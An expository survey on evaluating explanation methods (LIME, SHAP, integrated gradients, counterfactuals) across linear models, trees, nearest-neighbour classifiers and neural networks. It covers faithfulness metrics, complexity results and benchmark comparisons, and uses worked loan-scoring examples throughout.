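# Evaluating explanation quality across model classes, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large language models

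## Model classes, explanations and what quality means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning concerned with why a model produced a particular output. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models to score people, and somebody generally wants a reason for the score. Sometimes the law requires one. American lenders, for example, must send anyone they turn down a notice of the principal reasons (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Researchers have built many methods for producing reasons automatically, but telling the good ones from the bad has turned out to be harder, and comparing them across models that work in different ways is harder still.

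### Models, transparent and otherwise

Much of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, and returns a label, usually with a probability attached. The pieces of the input (columns of a table, pixels, words) are its features. Training fits the model to examples whose labels are already known. Models that compute their predictions in the same way form a model class, and the main ones are these:

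- A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression is the version that turns the sum into a probability.
- A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the features, ending in a label.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training examples and labels a new input by the vote of the k most similar ones.
- An ensemble pools the outputs of many models. A random forest, for instance, pools hundreds of decision trees.
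- A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, often millions of them or more.
- A large language model is a very large neural network for producing text, so a user can ask it for its reasons as well as its answer.

A small linear model or tree is transparent, meaning that a person can write out and follow the whole computation behind a prediction. Nobody can do this for a forest of a thousand trees, so explaining its predictions requires a separate procedure run on the finished model, which the literature calls post-hoc explanation. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) sorted model classes this way in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions. In their account, ensembles and neural networks need post-hoc analysis, while linear models, trees and nearest neighbours do not.

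The details of the survey make that line less clear, though. A person can work through a small tree from top to bottom. With a larger tree, they can still check each part but can't take in the whole, and past a certain size they can only analyse it mathematically. A nearest-neighbour classifier becomes less transparent in the same way when k is very high or the similarity measure is complicated. So transparency depends on the particular model and its size, not only on its class.

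Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They use the example of attention, the weights inside a language network that set how much it draws on each word. Some researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on this.

### What an explanation looks like

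The most studied form of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. Three methods for computing attributions are very common.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. To explain one prediction, LIME makes thousands of copies of the input with random words deleted or random patches greyed out, and runs the original model f on every copy. It then fits a linear model g to the outputs, minimising the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies z, where the weight π(z) shrinks as a copy gets less like the original input. LIME also caps the number of features g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation. LIME needs only f's outputs, so it works with any model class. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if f is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit well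 and there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on game theory. SHAP starts with the model's average prediction, as if no feature were known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. These changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over every possible order. In practice it approximates this average because there are usually too many orders to compute. The attributions and the average prediction sum exactly to the model's output. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, so the explanation essentially restates the model. Lundberg and Lee make the same point about simple models in general,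 writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

Integrated gradients needs a model with gradients, which in practice mostly means a neural network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes, and on its own it can mislead: if the output has already levelled off, a decisive feature gets a zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore pick a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, and accumulate gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input x. The attribution for feature i is

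(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

and the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the two outputs.

Requiring attributions to sum to the correct total does not determine a single right answer. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of its two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley averaging, the calculation behind SHAP, splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Both attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

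Explanations can also take non-numerical forms. A rule states conditions under which the model gives a label, such as "refuse if income is below 20,000 and there are two missed payments". A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would have altered the output. For example, with one missed payment, the loan would have been approved. An explanation by example points to similar training cases. Explanations can also be written in words, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates free-text reasons from chain-of-thought, in which the language model writes out steps before its answer. A self-explanation is a language model's own account of why it gave an answer, and it is not guaranteed to match the model's computation.

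### Faithful, plausible, useful

People use "good explanation" to mean several things, and switching between these meanings causes a lot of confusion. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows how much an explanation's plausibility can differ from its faithfulness to the model. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow, or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise. For one husky that the classifier labelled a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow, which seems a silly basis for the label but is what the classifier used. A heat-map highlighting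 the ears and muzzle would have been plausible but unfaithful, and could have left people trusting the classifier. Before seeing the real explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it, and afterwards only 3 did.

Sun's third quality is utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone do what they are trying to do. An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users will learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use human judgements of explanation quality at all.

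Simulatability is how well a reader, who may be a person or a program, can predict a model's outputs from a description of the model or from an explanation. It is attractive for comparing model classes because its definition does not depend on how the model computes or what form the explanation takes.

### Why a score is hard to read

*Unifying VXAI* (2026), a systematic review of automatic tests by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, found 362 publications that each proposed a new metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups are meant to measure faithfulness directly, which the review calls fidelity, and the field has no accepted way to choose among them. Few metrics have a threshold for a good score. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions, but the literature directly supports only two for explanations in natural language.

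A faithfulness metric measures how well an explanation matches a model whose workings are hidden. When a transparent model serves as its own explanation, the score is perfect by definition. Scores are also much harder to interpret across different models than across explanation methods for one model, because they depend on the model, the method and the test. A developer choosing between LIME and SHAP for one model can hold the model and the test fixed and vary only the method. A hospital choosing between a decision tree and a neural network, each with its own explanations, changes the model and usually the method as well, so a difference in scores could come from either.

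In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) test an explanation by turning it into one curve per feature, adding the curves, and measuring how well the sum reproduces the model's outputs on unseen data. A score of 1 means the sum reproduces them perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average output.

The quality of an explanation depends partly on the model being explained. Researchers used partial dependence curves, which trace the average prediction as one feature varies, to explain four models on synthetic data with strongly correlated features. With the same data, method and test, the sums of these curves scored 0.885 and 0.905 for two tree ensembles, but 0.541 for a neural network and 0.623 for a support vector machine, another smooth, non-transparent model. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that smooth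 models extrapolate badly to combinations of features that hardly ever occur, and partial dependence averages over those combinations. Interactions between features also lower the score, because if a model's output depends on two features jointly, no sum of single-feature curves can fully capture it.

The same explanation method can score differently on models that predict the same data about equally well. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that one faithfulness score for SHAP ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 across a set of such models for Californian house prices.

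The explanation method also affects the score. Averaged over 13 real datasets and the four kinds of model, SHAP scored 0.798 in Selbæk and Hammer's test and LIME 0.540. When they allowed a fitted multiplier for each curve, SHAP rose to 0.823 and LIME to 0.762, so most of the gap disappeared. Much of LIME's error therefore came from the scale of its curves. Whether that should count against LIME depends on whether the user needs the sizes of the effects or only their shape.

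Changing the test can reverse a ranking, not just shrink a gap. Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard faithfulness criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An explanation does well on sufficiency if the model's score hardly drops when only the words it names are kept, and on comprehensiveness if the score drops a lot when those words are deleted. The two criteria can disagree on an invented film-review classifier that starts every review at a 0.5 probability of being favourable, adds 0.3 once if "superb", "excellent" or both appear, and adds 0.1 for "moving". A review with all three words gets 0.9.

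| Explanation names | Drop when only that word stays | Drop when that word goes |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "moving" | 0.3 | 0.1 |

"Superb" scores higher on sufficiency, but "moving" scores higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting "superb" changes nothing while "excellent" is still there. The two metrics disagree even though nobody could dispute how this model works. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criterion "accurately reflects the model" leaves choices open, and that these have to be justified by the setting, such as the purpose of a loan notice. Metrics also disagree in practice. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, found two faithfulness metrics whose rankings of methods showed no correlation with those of the other metrics.

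A low score alone doesn't show what went wrong. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish faults in the model from faults in the attribution method or artefacts of altering the data. Inspecting the explanation doesn't settle the question either. In Dembinsky and colleagues' example of heat-maps for a photograph of a bird, an odd highlighted region may mean that the model is flawed and the explanation faithful, or that the model is fine and the explanation wrong.

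Simple models can help in four ways. First, when a model is transparent, researchers know in advance which features an explanation should name. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained logistic regressions and trees to use at most ten features per input and checked whether LIME named them. Second, a simple model can be used to measure explanation quality, as the plain sum of curves is in Selbæk and Hammer's test. Third, it can be the baseline predictor that an explanation has to beat. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiments, a linear model on the raw features predicted the true outcomes better than LIME's summed curves, at 0.883 against 0.845 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Fourth, a simple model can help explain a more complicated one with little computation, for instance by finding the training examples most similar to the input.

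## What linear models, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers reveal

Suppose a lender scores people on two features, income and debt. A linear model, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier all approve an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2. Each model is small enough to work through by hand, so nobody needs LIME or SHAP to find out how it reached its decision. Researchers use models like these to grade explanation methods for the same reason. But the three calculations contain different information, and each leaves out something the applicant might reasonably ask about.

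### One applicant, three models

The linear model computes 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 and approves any score of 0 or more. This applicant, with an income of 4 and a debt of 2, scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3. To divide the score into contributions from each feature, we have to compare the applicant with someone else. An average applicant, with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, scores 1. Of the 2-point difference, income accounts for 2 × (4 − 3) = 2 and debt for −3 × (2 − 2) = 0. Debt contributes nothing despite its larger weight, because this applicant owes the average amount. Compared with someone who has no income and no debt, income contributes 8 and debt contributes −6. Both pairs of numbers are correct, so even for a linear model, an attribution means little without the comparison behind it.

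The tree checks whether debt is at most 3 and then whether income is above 3. The applicant passes both checks and is approved, and this path through the tree is the explanation. Its exact thresholds help applicants see how close they came to a refusal. It doesn't give the amount each feature contributed, so it doesn't show whether income or debt mattered more.

The nearest-neighbour classifier stores five past applicants. It measures the straight-line distance from the new applicant to each of them and takes a vote among the nearest three (k = 3), instead of using a formula to calculate a score.

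| Past applicant (income, debt) | Past decision | Distance | Distance with income × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | approve | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 2) | approve | 1 | 10 |
| (3, 2) | refuse | 1 | 10 |
| (4, 5) | refuse | 3 | 3 |
| (4, 6) | refuse | 4 | 4 |

Two of the nearest three were approvals, so the classifier approves. If the lender switches to a smaller unit of income, which multiplies every income by 10, the nearest three become the applicants originally at (4, 1), (4, 5) and (4, 6), and the classifier refuses the same applicant by two votes to one. The lender can restore the other two models' old decisions by cutting the linear model's income weight from 2 to 0.2 and moving the tree's threshold from 3 to 30. The nearest-neighbour classifier has no weight to adjust, so whoever picked the units also decided, perhaps without noticing, how much a unit of income counts against a unit of debt.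 Practitioners usually rescale features to a common spread first, but that is also a choice about how much each feature counts.

Given the distance, the neighbours explain the vote exactly. They also show which past cases the decision depends on. If the lender deletes (4, 1) from the original records, (4, 5) takes its place and the vote changes to refusal. If the lender deletes (3, 2) instead, one refusal replaces another and the approval stands. But the neighbours don't show how important income or debt was.

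To see how the nearest-neighbour classifier's decision depends on income and debt, someone has to change the applicant's values and rerun the vote. With income held at 4, all three models approve debts up to 3 and refuse larger ones, if a tied vote counts as an approval. With debt held at 2, the linear model refuses incomes below 2.5 and the tree refuses incomes of 3 or less, but the nearest-neighbour classifier approves every income above zero. That is a strange lending rule, and inspecting the three neighbours would not have revealed it.

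### Many features, and distances inside a network

Neighbours are easy to compare when they have only two features. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual view of these classifiers as self-explanatory is too simple, because an example with hundreds or thousands of features may itself be too complicated to read. They trained a one-neighbour classifier to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in images of 784 pixels. For one test image of a 4, the nearest neighbour was another 4, which fully accounts for the label but doesn't show which pixels mattered. So they computed the smallest change that would make the classifier label the image a 9. It involved 13 pixels, in places where the two digits differ in structure.

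High dimension also makes the choice of neighbours less stable. Two random strings of 10,000 yes/no features differ in about 5,000 places, with a standard deviation of 50, so the nearest string in a large collection is only slightly nearer than the farthest. The effect is milder in real data, which have more structure. But when many distances are nearly equal, a small change in the scaling of the features can replace most of the neighbours that vote.

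A common remedy is to measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts or images so that similar items lie close together. Search systems that fetch relevant passages for a language model work this way. Anyone can still check the vote by listing the neighbours and counting their labels, but the distances are no longer transparent because they depend on everything the network did to produce the numbers.

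In an extreme case, the vote may explain very little. Suppose the network reduces each loan applicant to a single number, its estimate of the risk. The "neighbours" are then past applicants with similar estimates, and the vote largely repeats the network's estimate. People may still find such neighbours helpful as explanations, but the list doesn't explain why the network gave these applicants similar estimates.

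### How hard the exact answer is to find

Changing one applicant's features by hand is practical when there are only two. With 50 yes/no features there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, too many to check individually, so an exhaustive check is impractical unless the model's structure offers a shortcut. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes calling one model class more interpretable than another, for a given question about predictions, if the answer is easier to compute for the first class.

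Two of their questions matter most here. The first is how to change an input x as little as possible so that a model f changes its prediction. The answer is the input y closest to x with f(y) ≠ f(x). For yes/no features, "closest" means differing in the fewest features. The second is which features are enough to fix the prediction. The answer is the smallest set of features S such that every input agreeing with x on S gets the same label as x. This is a strict form of the sufficiency criterion, since a single exception rules a set out.

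The loan applicant shows that the two can differ. Raising debt above 3 reverses the decision of all three models. But it takes the values of both features to guarantee approval under the linear model and the tree, while a debt of 2 is enough under the nearest-neighbour classifier as long as income is positive.

Computer scientists sort problems by how the work grows with their size:

- Polynomial problems have a method whose running time grows at most like a fixed power of the size. These count as easy.
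- NP-complete problems have "yes" answers that are quick to check once someone produces the evidence, but nobody knows a polynomial method for finding it, and most researchers believe there is none. For coNP-complete problems it is the "no" answers that are quick to check.
- Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even with a free solver for NP-complete ones.
- #P-complete problems ask how many solutions there are, which researchers generally believe to be harder still.

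The table combines the 2020 results with the 2025 results for nearest neighbours. A decision diagram is a tree whose branches may rejoin, and a perceptron is a linear model with a yes/no output, like the loan formula. The multilayer networks are ordinary neural networks. "Checking a set" means testing whether a set of features fixes the prediction, and "counting" means finding how many inputs get a yes when some features stay fixed. The nearest-neighbour results are for a fixed odd k and don't cover counting.

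| Model | Smallest change | Checking a set | Smallest fixing set | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Perceptrons | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Multilayer networks | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | #P-complete |
| Neighbours, yes/no features, k = 1 | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete | – |
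| Neighbours, yes/no features, k ≥ 3 | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | – |
| Neighbours, straight-line distance | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | – |
| Neighbours, city-block distance, k = 1 | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete | – |
| Neighbours, city-block distance, k ≥ 3 | NP-complete | coNP-complete | NP-hard | – |

For a perceptron, sorting the features by their effect on the score makes it easy to find both the smallest change that reverses a decision and the smallest set of features that guarantees it when held fixed. Say a lender computes 3 × job + 2 × home + 1 × account − 2 from three yes/no features and approves at 0 or more. An applicant with all three scores 4. Removing the job, which has the largest weight, leaves 1, still an approval. Removing the home as well leaves −1, a rejection, so the smallest change is two features. With the job held fixed, the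 lowest possible score is 3 − 2 = 1, so the job alone guarantees approval.

For a tree, a program can work upwards from the leaves and record at each branch the fewest features it would have to flip to reach the opposite label. It can also easily check whether a set of fixed features guarantees the label, by following every branch compatible with those features and seeing whether all the leaves agree. Finding the smallest such set is hard because the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the number of features. Neural networks are harder to explain because they can represent any logical formula. For example, a single unit with weight −1 and a constant of 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, which is a logical "not". A general method for explaining networks would therefore have to solve arbitrary logic puzzles.

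In 2020, Barceló and colleagues found support for the folk belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than neural networks. Neither trees nor linear models came out ahead of the other, because finding the smallest fixing set is easier for perceptrons and counting is easier for trees. Since the ranking depends on the question, giving each model class a single interpretability score is a problem.

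The nearest-neighbour results are surprising because people routinely call this model transparent, and its vote is easy to count. With yes/no features and three or more neighbours, all three questions that both studies cover fall in exactly the same complexity classes as they do for a multilayer network. Explaining a prediction by its neighbours takes no extra computation, but explaining it by features can be as hard as it is for a neural network.

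The choice of distance also affects how hard it is to find the smallest change that flips a nearest-neighbour classifier's decision. With straight-line distance, the points equally far from two training examples form a flat boundary. In the loan example, the boundary between (4, 1) and (4, 5) is the line where debt equals 3, which is why the vote flipped there. The approved region is then a collection of flat-sided pieces, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point of each. City-block distance, which adds up the differences feature by feature, produces boundaries that bend. Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change under this distance is NP-complete even for a one-neighbour classifier with one positive and one negative training example, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of features.

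### Settling for less than the best explanation

Suppose a rule approves anyone who has a job and either savings or a guarantor, and an applicant has none of the three. "No job" is enough to guarantee refusal. "No savings and no guarantor" also guarantees it, but only when both parts are included. Both sets are irreducible, but only "no job" is the smallest possible. When it is easy to check whether a set guarantees the prediction, it is also easy to find an irreducible one by starting with all the features and going through them in turn, dropping each one if those left still guarantee the prediction.

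The literature can look contradictory if smallest fixing sets are confused with irreducible ones. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) lists finding the smallest fixing set for a decision tree as a polynomial problem, whereas the 2020 proof shows that it is NP-complete even for plain trees. The polynomial result probably concerns irreducible sets.

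Another relaxation allows exceptions, so a set of features need only preserve the prediction for, say, 95% of the possible values of the other features. This can shorten explanations that would otherwise be too long to be informative, but it doesn't necessarily make them easier to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites a proof that, for classifiers written as a certain kind of logical formula, the probabilistic version is extremely hard and belongs to a class of problems that combines searching with counting.

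Good counterfactuals can also be hard to approximate. Artelt and colleagues studied a common formulation that adds a penalty for missing the requested output to a penalty for the size of the change. For simple neural networks, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models with yes/no inputs, they proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the best, unless P = NP. The result is less worrying for a plain classifier, because the theorem covers models that output a number, where the user may request a value that is hard to hit. For a one-neighbour classifier, any training example with the other label is a counterfactual, although perhaps a distant one.

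### Exact Shapley values

SHAP values take more computation than finding a change that flips the prediction or a set of features that fixes it, because SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order of the features. Whether that average can be computed without going through every order depends on the model class and on details that are easy to leave out when reporting SHAP values.

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that, if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. Subtracting all the SHAP values from the prediction gives the average output. To compute SHAP values from averages, they showed that one can calculate the average output under several altered sets of feature probabilities and then solve a system of linear equations.

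The average output of a linear formula is easy to compute because it equals the formula applied to the average inputs. The average of a yes/no decision is harder to compute. If every feature is a fair coin flip, it is the share of all inputs that the model approves, so finding it is the counting problem again. A linear model's score is therefore easy to explain, but its decision is hard to explain. In the loan example, 2 for income and 0 for debt explain the score of 3 but not the decision to approve.

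Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found the same split in generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, found it in tree ensembles, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compared single models with ensembles. Together with the 2020 results, they give this picture for independent features:

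| Model | SHAP for a numerical output | SHAP for a yes/no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Single decision tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| Additive model with smooth curves | polynomial | #P-complete |
| Tree ensemble | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Neural network | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that computing exact SHAP values for a logistic regression's predicted probability is #P-hard. An analyst can avoid this problem by explaining the linear score behind the probability, but the score is a different output. Two teams could therefore report different exact SHAP values for the same model if one explained the probability and the other explained the score.

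Independence is also a big assumption, since people with high incomes can usually borrow more. When features depend on one another, SHAP splits into versions that fill in missing features differently. If an applicant's income is known but their debt is not, conditional SHAP averages over the debts of people with that income. Interventional SHAP averages over everybody's debts, and baseline SHAP uses a fixed reference value. Marzouk and colleagues proved that for trees, linear regression and tree ensembles with numerical outputs, the interventional and baseline versions can still be computed in polynomial time, even for quite rich patterns of dependence. The conditional version becomes NP-hard when the probabilities come directly from a dataset. Popular SHAP software typically computes the interventional version, so "exact SHAP for a tree" is a fair claim if it isn't taken to mean the conditional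 version.

Ensembles are hard to explain for different reasons depending on their members. Bassan and colleagues showed that several types of explanation remain tractable for a small number of trees but become intractable with just two linear models. Intuitively, a program can merge a few trees by going through combinations of their leaves, and three trees with 100 leaves each give at most a million combinations. But if one linear model requires a weighted total of at least 500 and another requires at most 500, both output yes only when some selection of weights adds up to exactly 500, and determining whether such a selection exists is an NP-complete problem. Shrinking the members doesn't help in general, since large ensembles of tiny models are hard to explain too.

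How width and depth affect the difficulty of explaining a neural network depends on the question. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied networks whose weights and internal signals take only the values −1 and +1. The main obstacle to computing SHAP for these networks is width, since the computation takes polynomial time if the layers stay below a fixed width, but capping the number of layers isn't enough. Depth does matter for the smallest-change question, which Barceló and colleagues (2020) found strictly harder to answer for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under a plausible but unproven complexity assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights.

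When exact SHAP values are infeasible to compute for a neural network, *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes bounds that provably contain them. If the bounds for two features don't overlap, an evaluator knows which feature has the larger value, which a sampled estimate can't guarantee.

Nearest-neighbour models also have exact Shapley values, but for training examples instead of features. Each value measures how much a training example, such as a past applicant, contributes to the model's performance on a test case. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) describes a method for the unweighted vote that values all N training examples in time proportional to N log N, roughly the time needed to sort them by distance. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) presents a method that is nearly as fast when some neighbours count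 more than others and the output is a number. Adding an example can change the output only if the example becomes one of the k nearest, so the method can group vast numbers of combinations into a few cases.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a real advantage in valuing data, because most other models would need retraining on every subset of the data to give exact values. These values do not replace feature attributions, though. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists the model classes with efficient exact methods, including trees, linear models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks, but it includes nearest neighbours only for valuing data.

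### Model size and usable answers

All these results concern the worst case as models grow without limit. A small lending model with 20 yes/no features has about a million possible inputs, and a laptop can run it on every one, so it makes no practical difference there that a problem is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues tried general-purpose solvers on one-neighbour classifiers with hundreds of features and around a thousand training examples, and found explanations in under two minutes, even for NP-complete problems.

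A polynomial result can be just as misleading, by making a problem look easier than it is. Their method for straight-line distance goes through as many as N²ᵏ flat-sided regions for N training examples, which is 10¹⁸ regions with 1,000 examples and k = 3. The running time is polynomial only because k is fixed, and they also proved that steep growth with k is probably unavoidable when finding the smallest change.

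*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) takes a more practical approach, looking for the quantities that make a problem hard, such as the size of the explanation or the number of rules in the model. If an applicant will only read explanations of up to three features, a program need only consider sets of three or fewer. Precision also matters. Bassan and colleagues found that for additive models whose features take a few set values, SHAP for yes/no decisions becomes manageable to compute if the weights are coarse. Rounding a model's weights could therefore make its exact explanations feasible to compute, but the explanations would be of a slightly different model.

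Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one in many applications. That seems sensible for an applicant who wants to know what to change, but less so for an auditor who needs to know that no smaller change exists. They also point out that the theory mostly covers yes/no or categorical features, so it is often unclear how far popular methods are from optimal on continuous data.

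None of this measures whether a person can follow the model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) questions the familiar claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not, partly because a linear model with a great many features, or a very deep tree, may be no easier to follow than a small network. For example, a network could have two hidden units, max(0, income − 3) and max(0, debt − 3), and approve a loan if the first minus ten times the second is above zero. The loan applicant gets 1 − 0 = 1, so the network approves the loan. A person can check that calculation in a few seconds but can't hold a linear model with 50,000 word weights in their head.

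An exact answer that is quick to compute isn't necessarily useful. Barceló and colleagues said in 2020 that they weren't offering the definitive notion of interpretability, since most definitions depend on people. Suppose a linear model approves anyone with at least 51 of 101 yes/no qualifications, and an applicant has them all. A computer can instantly find a smallest set of qualifications that fixes the decision, but that set contains 51 of them, and about 2 × 10²⁹ other sets would do equally well.

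## Testing explanation methods on models whose workings are known

To test an explanation method on a transparent model, researchers train or write the model and derive a reference explanation from its formula or tree. Then they run LIME, SHAP or another method on the model as if it were opaque, and score how closely the result matches the reference. Ribeiro and colleagues checked only whether LIME named the right features. Later studies also compare the order, signs and sizes of the attributions, and their results depend heavily on what is taken from the model as the reference.

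Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, distinguish testing explanations on models whose workings are known from two other tests also said to use "ground truth". The first compares explanations with features that human annotators marked as important, which measures plausibility. The second uses data built so that certain features determine the labels, and assumes that an accurate model must use those features. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software benchmark for explanation methods, describe how that assumption can fail. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D closely track them. A model can then predict accurately from C and D, and the test will mark an explanation that correctly names C and D as wrong.

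### Measuring agreement

OpenXAI uses six agreement scores that Krishna and colleagues had proposed earlier. All six rank features by the absolute value of their attribution, and four use only the K highest-ranked features.

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top K features that the explanation and the reference have in common.
- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
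- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of all pairs of features that both lists put in the same order.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

Here is an invented example with five features of a loan application.

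| Position | Reference | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income, +5 | income, +7 |
| 2 | debt, −4 | debt, +5 |
| 3 | savings, +3 | missed payments, −4 |
| 4 | missed payments, −2 | savings, +2 |
| 5 | years at address, +1 | years at address, +1 |

With K = 4, feature agreement is perfect because both lists have the same top four features. Sign agreement is 0.75 because debt has the wrong sign, and rank agreement is 0.5 because savings and missed payments have swapped places. Only income has both the right sign and the right rank, so signed rank agreement is 0.25. Pairwise agreement and rank correlation are both 0.9, even though the explanation shows debt as having helped the applicant.

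The scores also have different chance levels. Two random orders agree on half of all pairs, so a pairwise score of 0.6 is poor. Feature agreement rises with K and is always 1 when K equals the total number of features. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculate it for a range of K values and report the area under the curve, alongside the score of a method that assigns importance at random.

### Coefficients as the reference

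OpenXAI takes the coefficients of a logistic regression as the reference explanation. It includes results on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications with 23 features. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input.

| Method | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
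| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.923 |
| Gradient × input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.599 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.603 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.500 |

SHAP scores barely better than guessing, and worse than guessing on rank agreement. But the perfect scores of other methods follow from algebra. If a logistic regression outputs a probability p, its gradient for feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ. The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradients always have the same order and signs as the coefficients. Standard integrated gradients also multiplies by the feature's distance from the baseline, which would normally break this match, so the benchmark's version presumably omits that step.

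SHAP's low score has a similar cause. SHAP compares each person with the average, and in the previous section's linear loan model it gave the applicant 2 for income and 0 for debt. The model's coefficients are 2 for income and −3 for debt, which ranks debt first, so SHAP's feature agreement at K = 1 is zero. For someone with a debt of 1, SHAP gives debt +3 because owing less than average raised the score, and this counts as a sign error because the coefficient is −3. SHAP's values are correct in both cases, but they measure how far a feature moved this person's score from the average, while a coefficient measures how much one more unit would change the score.

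Carmichael and Scheirer therefore call raw coefficients an inappropriate reference for SHAP. They instead multiply each coefficient by the feature's value and adjust for the baseline. In an earlier version of the work, *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021), they make a related complaint about Guidotti's 2021 test of explanations for synthetic models, which used gradients as the reference on tabular data. A feature can have a negative gradient and still make a positive contribution, as with the applicant whose debt was below average. Gradients are therefore a bad reference for methods that report contributions, though they would be a sensible one if the applicant wanted to know what to change.

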